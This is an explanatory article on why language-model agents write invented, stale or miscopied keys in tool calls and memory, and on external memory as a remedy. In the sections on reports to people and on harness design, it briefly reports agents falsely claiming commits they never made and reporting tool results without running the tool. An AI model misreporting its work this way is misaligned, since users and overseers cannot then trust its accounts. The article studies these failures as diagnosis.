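# Invented keys in language-model agents, and external memory as a remedy

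## Agents, tools and the keys they use

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit software and search databases. To act on an item in a database or file system, an agent has to give its key, an exact string such as an order number, a file path or the label of a saved note. Models occasionally write an invented key, one that appears nowhere in their input and belongs to no record. Developers have tried several remedies, from changing the prompt to adding memory outside the model.

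### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with its own number. A long order number usually takes several tokens. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it has to store the conversation and resend all of it each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*.

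That software is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes its cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness builds a prompt out of its instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
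3. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the call and its result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a call.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of calls.

A tool call is only text. In Willison's example of a question about the weather, the model ends its output with a function name and a city in brackets. The harness finds that string and runs the function. The model has no other contact with the weather service, or with a database or disk. The harness passes the model's argument to the function whether or not it is correct.

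### The context, and what drops out of it

The context is all the text available to the model when it writes its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, counts the instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool results and the new output as context. The context window is the maximum size of the context. In late 2026 it is a million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others, and a prompt that exceeds it produces an error.

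Context length is limited partly because, in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token can attend to every other token. This means $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, so a full window of a million tokens has $10^{12}$ pairs. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Their recall of details gets gradually worse as the context grows, well before the window is full, so developers have a reason to shorten the context even when there is room left.

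Agents fill a context window quickly. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial by Isabella He (2026), an agent read and compared eight scientific reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. By the fifth request the context held 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from files. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after the third request.

Harnesses shorten the context in two main ways, which affect keys differently. One is to clear old tool results. With the default settings in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent tool uses and leaves a placeholder for each result removed. The model's own calls stay in place, including their arguments. An order number that the model has typed into a call therefore remains in the context, but an item number that appeared only in a cleared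 result is gone until the agent makes the call again.

The other way is compaction, in which a summary replaces the whole history. When Isabella He repeated the task with compaction switched on, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all eight documents, and the next request was 5,635 tokens. Of the six details she searched for, the summary contained the three main facts but none of the three figures from appendix tables. This test can't establish a rate of loss, because it covered one summary and she chose the details in advance as likely or unlikely to survive. Still, an order number seems more like a table entry than a main fact, because the story of a refund makes sense without it. Developers can reduce the loss by asking for identifiers in the summary instructions, and one of Anthropic's default summary prompts includes a request for relevant file paths. Even so, Anthropic's documentation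 lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as less suitable for compaction.

Some keys never reach the context. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool for the messaging service Slack that can return results in a detailed or a concise format. One result takes 206 tokens in the detailed format and 72 in the concise one, partly because the concise format leaves out the identifiers. Without them, the agent can read a thread but cannot fetch the replies to it.

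### Exact look-up and similarity search

A key-value store holds each value under a key, and a program gets the value back by giving the same key. The look-up has two possible outcomes:

$$\text{get}(k) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if the store holds } v \text{ under the key } k \\ \text{"not found"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lookup fails unless the key matches exactly, as the code for the retail part of *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), shows. *τ-bench* is a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers through database tools. Its function for exchanging goods first checks whether the order number is among the keys of the order table, and if not, it returns "Error: order not found". Order numbers there start with a "#", and the lookup fails if the agent leaves it out, which is presumably why the tool's description warns the model about it.

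Similarity search works differently. A program turns every record into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same with the query $q$ and returns the record whose vector $x_i$ is nearest, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{search}(q) = \arg\max_i \frac{q \cdot x_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert}$$

A similarity search of a non-empty store always returns the nearest record, however poor the match, unless the developer has set a minimum score. This is useful for a query like "the customer with the broken toaster". But a search for an order number that does not exist will return some other order, and only comparing the two numbers would reveal the mismatch. An exact look-up fails visibly in that case. If the wrong key happens to belong to a real record, however, an exact look-up returns that record as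 readily as the right one.

An agent's memory can take either form. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, name key-value stores and vector databases among the options, along with plain text, graphs and mixtures of these. For a single agent, their formula for the next action comes to

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, including the visible history, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory, $Q$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the policy, in practice the language model. The formula gives a convenient way to locate the source of a key. The model can copy a key into $a_t$ from the observation, from the retrieved memory or from the task. If the key is in none of these, the model has supplied it.

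### A refund, step by step

Consider a small shop whose support agent can refund orders. The shop is imaginary, but its order numbers have the same format as those in *τ-bench*, and its store holds three orders:

| Order number | Customer | Item | Status | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #W5918302 | Ana Ruiz | toaster | delivered | $48 |
| #W5918320 | Tom Blake | headphones | delivered | $95 |
| #W7046129 | Ana Ruiz | office chair | delivered | $210 |

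The tool `get_order(order_id)` returns the order's record, and `refund_order(order_id)` pays the price back to whoever placed the order. The agent also has a small key-value memory outside the context. It can save a note with `write(key, value)`, fetch it with `read(key)`, remove it with `delete(key)` and see all existing keys with `list()`.

Ana Ruiz writes that the toaster from order #W5918302 arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, offers a refund and saves a note. Ana wants to think about it and comes back the next day in a new conversation, so nothing from the first one is in the context. She accepts the refund, and the agent finds its note and pays. The whole run takes six calls:

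| Call | Key the model must write | Where the key comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order("#W5918302")` | order number | Ana's message |
| `write("refund-ruiz", "#W5918302, cracked toaster, $48")` | memory key, and the order number inside the note | the memory key is new; the order number is in Ana's message and the record |
| `list()` | none | |
| `read("refund-ruiz")` | memory key | the result of `list()` |
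| `refund_order("#W5918302")` | order number | the note |
| `delete("refund-ruiz")` | memory key | the result of `list()` |

The model writes a key six times. It can choose the string only when it names the note, because saving the note creates that key. The other five times, it has to reproduce an existing string exactly. These include the order number inside the note, which no tool checks, so a wrong digit would be saved to memory and look like a fact when the note is read the next day.

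Even a short run in the actual benchmark can involve longer keys. *LifeMem* (2026) prints one in which a customer returns an electric kettle and a wall clock. The model writes the order number in two calls, and the second call also needs two ten-digit item numbers and a credit card identifier. The customer had given the order number and the card but had named the goods only in words, so the model had to get the item numbers from the order record.

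An ordinary program keeps the order number in a variable and passes it by reference, so the function that pays the refund gets exactly the string that the first function received. An agent retypes the number token by token at every call and can make a mistake each time.

Now take the same refund with the number missing. This time Ana stays in one long conversation. The agent looks up her order but saves no note, and she goes on to ask about the warranty on her chair and about delivery times. The context fills up and the harness compacts it. According to the summary, Ana Ruiz wants a refund for a cracked toaster, the agent has checked the order, and the price was $48. The order number is not in the summary. (Had the harness cleared old tool results instead, the number would still be there, in the agent's own call to `get_order`.)

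Ana agrees to the refund, and `refund_order` needs her order number. The number is no longer in the context, but the tool's description is, and it gives the format of an order number, as the descriptions in *τ-bench* do with the example "#W0000000". The model writes `refund_order("#W5918274")`. The invented number has the correct format, but no such order exists, so the store returns "Error: order not found".

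The agent should then ask Ana for the number or look for it elsewhere. In one transcript that Yao and colleagues print, a customer cannot remember an order number. The agent has already fetched the customer's profile, which lists three orders, and it tries the first, which contains both of the items in question. The key was in the agent's context, though not in the customer's messages, so the agent had real numbers to choose from.

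Ana's agent has none, and it is lucky to get an error message. Seven digits allow ten million order numbers, so a model picking one at random would hit one of the 1,000 orders in *τ-bench* once in 10,000 tries. In a shop with a million orders and the same format, it would hit a real order once in ten tries, and `refund_order` would then pay a stranger. Models do not pick digits at random, so the true odds could be higher or lower.

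## What counts as a key that does not exist

The number #W5918274, which Ana's agent wrote, belongs to no order in the shop. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *To Know is to Construct*, call an error of this kind a structural hallucination. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for fluent model output that has no basis.) Their definition concerns agent memory, where the model reaches a saved entry by generating its key. Let $S$ be the finite set of valid keys and $\hat{k}$ the key that the model generates in a context $c$. The key is a structural hallucination if and only if

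$$\hat{k} \notin S$$

A key can be plausible and still not exist. The agent's note is stored only under "refund-ruiz", so `read("ruiz-refund")` fails, even though "ruiz-refund" would be just as good a name.

Zheng and colleagues contrast this with retrieval noise. A similarity search chooses among existing records, so the key it returns is always in $S$, although the record may be irrelevant. A model that writes keys freely can produce either a key outside $S$ or a valid key for an irrelevant record. They aim for memory access with $P(\hat{k} \notin S \mid c) = 0$ and achieve it by restricting what the model can generate. An agent that meets this condition could still choose the wrong record every time, for example by refunding Tom Blake's headphones when Ana asks about her toaster.

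The definition tests only whether a key exists, which depends on the store. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a temperature sensor on a soldering line with three valid names. The process engineers call it TT-4201, the program that controls the line uses %IW64, and the factory's production system uses ReflowZone4. A name that is valid in one system may match nothing in another. So $S$ must be the set of keys in the store that the call reaches, at the time of the call.

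### What the context contained

A second test is whether the key was in the context when the model wrote it. Together the two tests give four combinations:

| In the context? | In the store? | Name | Example from the shop | Result of the look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | shown and existing | `get_order("#W5918302")`, after Ana gives the number | the record |
| yes | no | stale key | `read("refund-ruiz")`, after the agent has deleted the note | "not found" |
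| no | yes | lucky guess | `refund_order("#W5918320")`, when only Tom Blake's order has that number | a real record, often the wrong one |
| no | no | invented key | `refund_order("#W5918274")` | "not found" |

A guess is "lucky" here only in the sense that the look-up succeeds. The one in the table sends Tom $95.

Structural hallucination covers both stale and invented keys. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two for web addresses that models cite. If an address fails, they look for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and call it stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. They argue that stale addresses call for a fresher search index or a check after writing, while hallucinated ones call for better grounding when the model writes.

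The archive never stored some real pages, and if one of those pages is now dead, it counts as hallucinated. This error raises the measured hallucination rates, although Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds overall. The archive also has no record of what was in the model's context. A model could reproduce a dead address from its training data without searching for anything. Under the two tests in the table, that address is an invented key, even though it once worked.

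For the context test, searching the context for the string isn't quite enough. It also matters whether the string appeared there as the key of a real record. Ana might mistype her order number and the agent might copy the typo, or it might copy "#W0000000", the example in the tool's description. Both strings are in the context and neither is in the store, but they aren't stale, because they never belonged to an order.

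Researchers can easily slip from one test to the other. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that monitor industrial equipment, defines a "referential" hallucination as a reference to an entity, observation or result absent from the earlier steps of the run, which is a context test. Taken literally, this definition would flag an agent's first call for naming the chiller in the user's question, since there are no earlier steps. But the instructions for the language model that judged the runs describe the same category as references to things "that do not exist", which is an existence test. Human reviewers found referential hallucinations in 17 runs, and the judge flagged only three of those. Badave and colleagues attribute the misses to the difficulty of reasoning across steps, but the change of definition may also have contributed.

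Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, give a more practical version of the context test, for tool calls in medical research. They count an argument value as ungrounded if it doesn't match the expected answer, anything written in the request, the tool's definition, or an option that their software derives from these. As they point out, this undercounts invented values, because a value passes if it appears anywhere in the request, even in connection with something else. A guess that happens to match the expected answer also passes.

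### Miscopied keys and wrong valid keys

The table classifies a string but doesn't show how the model produced it. Suppose the context contains #W5918302 and the model swaps two neighbouring digits when copying it. If it swaps the last two, it writes #W5918320, which is Tom's order. If it swaps the 3 and the 0, it writes #W5918032, which matches no order. The same kind of slip produces a lucky guess in the first case and an apparently invented key in the second. A key is miscopied if the right key was in the context and the model reproduced it with an error.

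A key that resembles a real one may have been invented rather than miscopied. In an experiment with simulated factories, Chethan (*Template-as-Ontology*, 2026) gave a model tool definitions but no list of valid identifiers. The model wrote the fault code BOND-VOID-002, where the store had BND-VOID-001. It had no list to copy from, so it made up a code that followed the usual pattern.

A key that is valid but wrong usually passes both tests. If Ana asks for a refund on the toaster and the agent writes the number of her office chair, that key is in both the context and the store. Catching this error requires a third test, which checks whether the key belongs to the intended record.

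Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built tasks around this error in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026). In one, the agent has to cancel a flight booked under the name Sophia Silva. Its search returns reservation FR-5113 and a count of two matching reservations. An agent that cancels FR-5113 straight away has used a real key that it was entitled to use, but may have cancelled another Sophia Silva's flight. Most of the older agents tested usually cancelled it straight away. The newest ones opened the second reservation and cancelled neither.

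The fault may lie with the search tool rather than the model. If the tool returns only the first match and gives no sign of a second, the agent may be unable to tell whether one record matches or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that when everything an agent can look up is the same in both cases, it will act without asking equally often in each. An agent can therefore copy a key perfectly and still change the wrong record.

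Tzanis and Klontzas make the same distinction between choosing and inventing. Their system picks each value from a list of options and never generates text. When a request left out a required value, the system occasionally used another value from the request instead. They class this as a wrong choice, not an invention.

Causes and outcomes need separate records because neither can be inferred from the other. "Order not found" can follow from an invented key, a miscopied key, a stale key or a customer's typo, and an invented key may produce no error. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan describes an agent reporting on faults at a factory's bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the agent wrote BOND-1. The database returned zero rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of fault reports on the line that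 week. A log of outcomes alone would show a successful query with an empty result.

Even a careful definition can be applied inconsistently. *Template-as-Ontology* defines an empty result as a valid query that finds nothing, not a hallucination. For 72 calls made without a list of valid identifiers, it reports 31 fabricated identifiers and, separately, 27 empty results. But a later passage attributes all 27 empty results to fabricated identifiers, which would raise the number of fabrications from 31 to 58. To settle such a question, a researcher needs the string the model wrote, the context and the stored keys at that moment, and the intended record, as well as the tool's response.

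### Guesses, rules and new names

A guess that hits the right record fails the context test, even though it is not a structural hallucination and causes no visible error. The failure matters because one lucky guess is no reason to expect another. The experiment in *Template-as-Ontology* contains three borderline cases. Chethan ran the six factories one after another in a single conversation, and the model sometimes reused an identifier such as "S1", which was in the context as the name of a station in an earlier factory. The new factory also had a station called S1, so the call counted as correct even though the two stations were different.

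The format of the keys affects how often a guessed key exists. In a small shop with seven-digit order numbers, a guess rarely matches a real order. But five of Chethan's six factories name their stations S1 to S6, so a guess that follows this pattern will always match a real station there, and the model's errors will be valid keys for the wrong station instead of invented keys.

Some keys don't appear in the context but can be derived from it. Suppose the agent has read in the shop's instructions that each day's refunds go into a file named "refunds-" followed by the date. It can then open `refunds-2026-12-04.csv` without having seen that name. It makes sense to count the key as shown, because the context determines it completely. Badave and colleagues allow for this in their general definition of hallucination, which accepts content that follows from the evidence. Tzanis and Klontzas also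 allow for it, and their software builds file paths from parts written in the request.

A format narrows the choice of key less than a rule of this kind does. The date rule gives exactly one name for each day, while "#W and seven digits" fits every possible order number and gives no reason to choose one over another. BOND-VOID-002 has the same problem. If a key follows from a rule and the look-up fails, the failure may be informative. The shop may have made no refunds that day, in which case the agent made no mistake and "not found" is the correct answer.

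New keys turn the existence test around. When the agent calls `write("refund-ruiz", ...)` for the first time, the key is supposed to be missing from the store. The danger is that it already exists, because another customer called Ruiz has a note under the same name and the new note overwrites it. Zheng and colleagues themselves have to let the model generate keys outside $S$. When no existing key suits a new piece of conversation, their system lifts its restriction, lets the model propose new keys and adds them:

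$$S^{(t)} = S^{(t-1)} \cup K_{\text{nov}}$$

Here $K_{\text{nov}}$ is the set of proposed keys that were not in $S^{(t-1)}$. Taken literally, the definition makes each of them a structural hallucination until the system saves it. It is more sensible to apply the definition to reading, changing and deleting entries, but not to creating them. A harness can enforce this only if it can determine which operation the agent intends, and it can't if a single `write` call both creates and overwrites entries.

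### Keys in reports to people

An agent can also put a key into a message to its user, where nothing looks it up. Coding agents do this when they report a commit, a saved version of a project in the version-control program Git. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string computed from the commit's contents. *“Commit created” — but it isn’t* (Evdokimova, 2026) collects public complaints that several coding agents reported commits that exist on no branch. Evdokimova works for a company that sells a coding agent, and a collection of complaints can't show how common the problem is.

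If the agent reports a commit it never made and gives a hash that appears neither in the context nor in the repository, the hash is an invented key. But the main error is the false report, which would be false even without a hash. The agent might also quote the hash of an older commit, which is a real key attached to work it never did. No tool receives the hash, so no error message appears and the user has to look it up. Evdokimova recommends that users run `git log` themselves, since output the agent pastes into the chat is also text from the model.

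Conversely, some keys work for the agent but mean nothing to the reader. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on four scripted research and business projects, which produced 480 replies. They separated what the requester had seen (their own messages and files, and the agent's earlier replies) from the agent's tool results, notes and saved memory. A reply failed if the requester could not interpret it from what they had seen, if it was in the wrong language or if it did not answer the request. Another language model judged the replies from the requester's position. On a separate set of 300 replies, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time.

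Of the 480 replies, 258 failed. Of the failed replies, 42% contained a label that the agent had coined, such as "crn_hierbm25_L", and 46% pointed to material that the requester had never seen. Whether a key has been "shown" depends on who has to use it. For example, one reply cited "R07", the identifier a literature index had given the agent for a paper. R07 passes both tests for the agent, which could use it to fetch the paper, but it fails the context test for the requester.

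External memory that preserves a key for the agent can also carry a private name into a message to someone else. About 23% of the coined labels first appeared in memory documents that the agent had written in earlier sessions and that the harness loaded into a later one. Memory doesn't have to have this effect, since none of the 18 failed replies from GPT-5.6 Sol contained a coined label.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to reduce the failures at 256 points in the projects. Telling the model that the user had not seen its work lowered the failure rate only from 52% to 50%. A message that listed what the reply must contain, including a definition of every name new to the user, lowered it to 43%. When a second model rewrote the original reply to meet the same requirements, the rate fell to 36%.

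### The survey's categories and invented tool names

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides agent hallucinations by the stage at which they occur into reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication hallucinations. The missing commit fits the survey's definition of an execution hallucination, in which the agent claims to have completed steps that it did not complete. This type also includes "tool calling hallucinations", in which the agent leaves out some of a tool's arguments or gives incorrect or fabricated ones, as in the refund call with the invented order number.

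The term "memorization hallucinations" covers any reliance on outdated, fabricated or confused memories, whether or not the agent invents a key. It has two subtypes. In a memory retrieval hallucination, the agent retrieves irrelevant or non-existent information. In the survey's example, the agent has one meeting stored for today and another for tomorrow, and reports both as tomorrow's, although no key is missing. In a memory update hallucination, the agent changes or deletes the wrong content. For example, a user cancels tomorrow morning's meetings and the agent clears the whole day, which it could do using only valid keys.

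The survey's division helps locate an error in the agent's work, but it doesn't separate invented keys from wrong valid ones. The phrase "irrelevant or non-existent" covers the two errors that Zheng and colleagues distinguish. The call `read("ruiz-refund")` could also be classified as either a tool call with a fabricated argument or a failed memory retrieval.

Lin and colleagues also include invented tools. In their example, a user asks for sights in Kyoto and the agent calls "get kyoto travel info", although the tool it needs is named "recommend tourist spots". A tool name works much like a key, because the harness uses it to find a function. But the harness normally puts every tool name in the context, so a name missing from the context is also missing from the store, and lucky guesses are rare. They become possible when the harness has many tools and loads only some of them for each task.

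A full list does not prevent every error of this kind. Tzanis and Klontzas gave nine language models the definitions of 157 tools. None ever called a tool that did not exist, but three used argument names that the tools lacked. All nine invented some argument values, mostly settings, file paths and options that the user never stated.

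## Why a model invents a key or miscopies one

Invented and miscopied keys have different causes, so they need different remedies. Supplying a missing key would keep the model from inventing one, but it would not prevent miscopying, because in that case the right key is already in the context.

### From a missing key to a plausible guess

In the shop, compaction removed Ana's order number and the agent wrote `refund_order("#W5918274")`. Four things led to that call:

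1. The model has learned what order numbers look like. Its training text contained many identifiers, and the tool's description shows the format.
2. The tool's definition demands a value, because `refund_order` has one required argument.
3. Nothing in the context supplies the value.
4. The model has to continue the text anyway, and the likeliest continuation is a string in the right format.

The last step follows from the way a model generates text, one token at a time. In a context $c$, the probability of a whole key $k$, made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

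$$P(k \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

After the opening quotation mark, "#W" is almost certain. The model then gives a high probability to a digit coming next, but has little information favoring one digit over another. If it spread its probability evenly over the ten million possible numbers, each would have a chance of about one in ten million, but together they would have nearly all of the probability. The model is therefore almost certain to produce an invented number.

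Before opening the call, the model could have asked Ana for the number or looked for it with another tool. That choice matters because the call itself has no natural place for "I don't know". Some researchers test how models handle this choice by leaving out a required value.

The harness can add to the problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs of 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The prompt described the tools but didn't name their parameters, so the models made up names, such as `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. The harness also let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one output, and accepted the answer without running the tool. Depending on the model, agents reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, which Gurram attributes largely to the harness.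 A model that keeps writing after its own call has no result to copy, so it makes up a plausible one. A harness that runs each call before the model continues, like the one in Codex, prevents this.

### The argument that guessing pays

These steps explain what a guess looks like, but not why a model guesses when it could abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to how developers train and score models. Their argument runs as follows:

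1. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.
2. A model trained to imitate text will get some of these facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.
3. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
4. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
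5. Developers optimise models for these benchmarks, so the models keep guessing.

To prove the second premise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. They take a mix of half valid answers and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

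$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. It is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If it were large, rescaling the probabilities could improve the predictions. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones has to make many errors. For facts of this kind, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

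The third premise rests on a check of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

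Models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues agree. Their bound applies only to models with a small $\delta$, and later training can change $\delta$. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 26% wrong and got 22% right, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 75% wrong and got 24% right. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put o4-mini slightly ahead. Such scoring can favour a model that guesses, but the two models differ in too many ways to show that it made o4-mini guess.

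The fifth premise has the least evidence. Kalai and colleagues analyse how benchmarks are scored, but they don't train one model under two scoring rules and compare the results. There is also a rival explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers often train models on human ratings, and that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. Models would then learn to guess even if the scoring of every benchmark changed.

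### From facts to keys

The statistical part of the argument applies well to keys. A seven-digit order number is more arbitrary than a birthday, with 9,999,999 wrong numbers for each right one, and a private shop's orders were probably never in the training text. The proof assumes that the questions resemble those in training, which is doubtful for a private shop, but Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when that assumption fails. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides some evidence that models behave much the same way when asked about made-up concepts as when asked about rare ones. In those tests, though, the made-up name comes from the question, while in a tool call the model invents the key itself.

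The scoring part of the explanation applies less well to keys. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, but a guess at Ana's order number is right once in ten million. An agent can also ask the customer or search for the order, which a model answering a quiz usually can't do. *τ-bench* scores the final state of the database, so an agent that asks Ana and refunds the right order gets the point. Guessing is a better strategy when keys follow a pattern, like the factory stations named S1 to S6, or when the agent has searched and found nothing.

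Scoring may contribute indirectly to the invention of long random keys. Models could learn to always answer from questions where guessing raises their score, and keep the habit when they call tools. Kalai and colleagues don't test this. In one respect, abstaining should be easier with keys than with facts, because a model only has to check whether an order number is in its context, whereas with a birthday it has to judge its own knowledge.

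### Does reasoning help?

Developers now train many models to reason before they act. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made models more likely to hallucinate tools, even though reasoning might help a model notice that a key is missing. For each of 296 tools, the study used requests that only that tool could answer, then withheld it. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. Another language model judged the responses, counting a response as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or used the irrelevant one.

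They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call and the other did not:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
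| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training the model to reason about school mathematics, without tools, also raised both rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. Both versions had the same data and rewards, which supports this conclusion. But the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, so some of the difference may be due to how much more it had learned.

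Results for newer models were milder. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant one. Even 5.4% is far below the older model's 34.8% with no tool before any extra training, so other parts of the training must matter a great deal. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, though that claim is not specific to tools.

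Neither result is enough to answer the question for keys. In these tests the necessary tool was missing, so the right response was to refuse, whereas Ana's agent has the right tool and lacks only the value to pass to it.

### How attention copies a string

If the key is in the context, the model has to find it and reproduce it. It does both through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer of the model has several attention heads. For the token at position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to that point a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weights add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of vectors $v_j$ computed from the tokens at those positions:

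$$o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If nearly all of an attention head's weight falls on one position, the head passes on the information from that position almost unchanged, which makes copying possible. If the weight is spread over several positions, the head outputs a blend of their information.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, identified heads that do this work. They gave the model Llama-3.1-8B a list of words with numbers, one pair to a line, such as "scallops:84", and asked for the number that belonged to one of the words. This resembles the task of Ana's agent, which has to find the order number that goes with the toaster. The model does it in two stages:

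1. A gather head collects the information from each line into the line break at its end. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) calls these line breaks "transport" tokens.
2. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt gives most of its weight to the line break that matches the question, and passes on the number stored there.

With 20 pairs in the list, the intact model answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 76% when Bick and colleagues disabled one gather head and to 62% when they disabled one aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the list grew. The model has 1,024 heads, so its accuracy on this task depends heavily on a few of them.

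The 85.6% isn't a general rate of correct copying. In lists this short, the effect of individual heads was clear only when the prompt ended without the usual space before the answer, which makes the text unnatural for the model. The numbers were also much shorter than most keys.

The same work provides evidence on whether invention and miscopying differ inside the model. Bick and colleagues read the answers in two ways. In the first, the model wrote ten tokens freely, so it could invent a number that wasn't in the list. In the second, they took whichever number in the list the model gave the highest probability, so it could choose the wrong number but not invent one. They report that the heads responsible for hallucinated numbers differ from those that find the right one.

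This disagrees with an earlier study, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues. They found a small set of "retrieval heads" that copy text from the context, and held that the activity of these heads explains whether a model is faithful to its input or hallucinates. They scored each head by its share of successful copying, which *DeCoRe* (2024) writes as

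$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the right answer and $g_h$ the set of tokens that the head copies. A head that copies four of the five tokens in an order number scores 0.8. Bick and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues used only free writing, which mixes failures to find a value with inventions. That is a fair criticism, but they state their own finding in a single sentence and don't list the heads behind the hallucinated numbers.

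A long key is harder to copy than these short numbers because the model must keep its place as it copies. Suppose the context contains both Ana's order, #W5918302, and Tom's, #W5918320, and the model needs Ana's. Once it has written "#W59183", the next digit could be 0 or 2. Some attention heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the latest tokens and copy whatever followed. They would find both digits here, so the model has to use the rest of the context to choose between them. If it chooses 2 and goes on copying, it writes Tom's order number exactly.

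A key can also be in the context but too far back for the model to use. Lin and colleagues list this as one cause of agent hallucinations, and note that agents with very long inputs may rely too heavily on the most recent tokens. The model is then in a similar position to Ana's agent after compaction, and may guess the key.

### The error rate per token

Small errors add up over a long key. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 99.9% and a key takes 24 tokens, as a long random identifier might. Both figures are assumptions. If the errors are independent, the probability that the copy fails is

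$$1 - 0.999^{24} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 failures in 100 copies. The risk rises with the length of the key and with the number of times the agent writes it:

| Tokens in the key | One copy fails | At least one of ten copies fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 21.3% |

This is the case for giving the model short aliases in place of UUIDs, the 36-character identifiers that many databases use.

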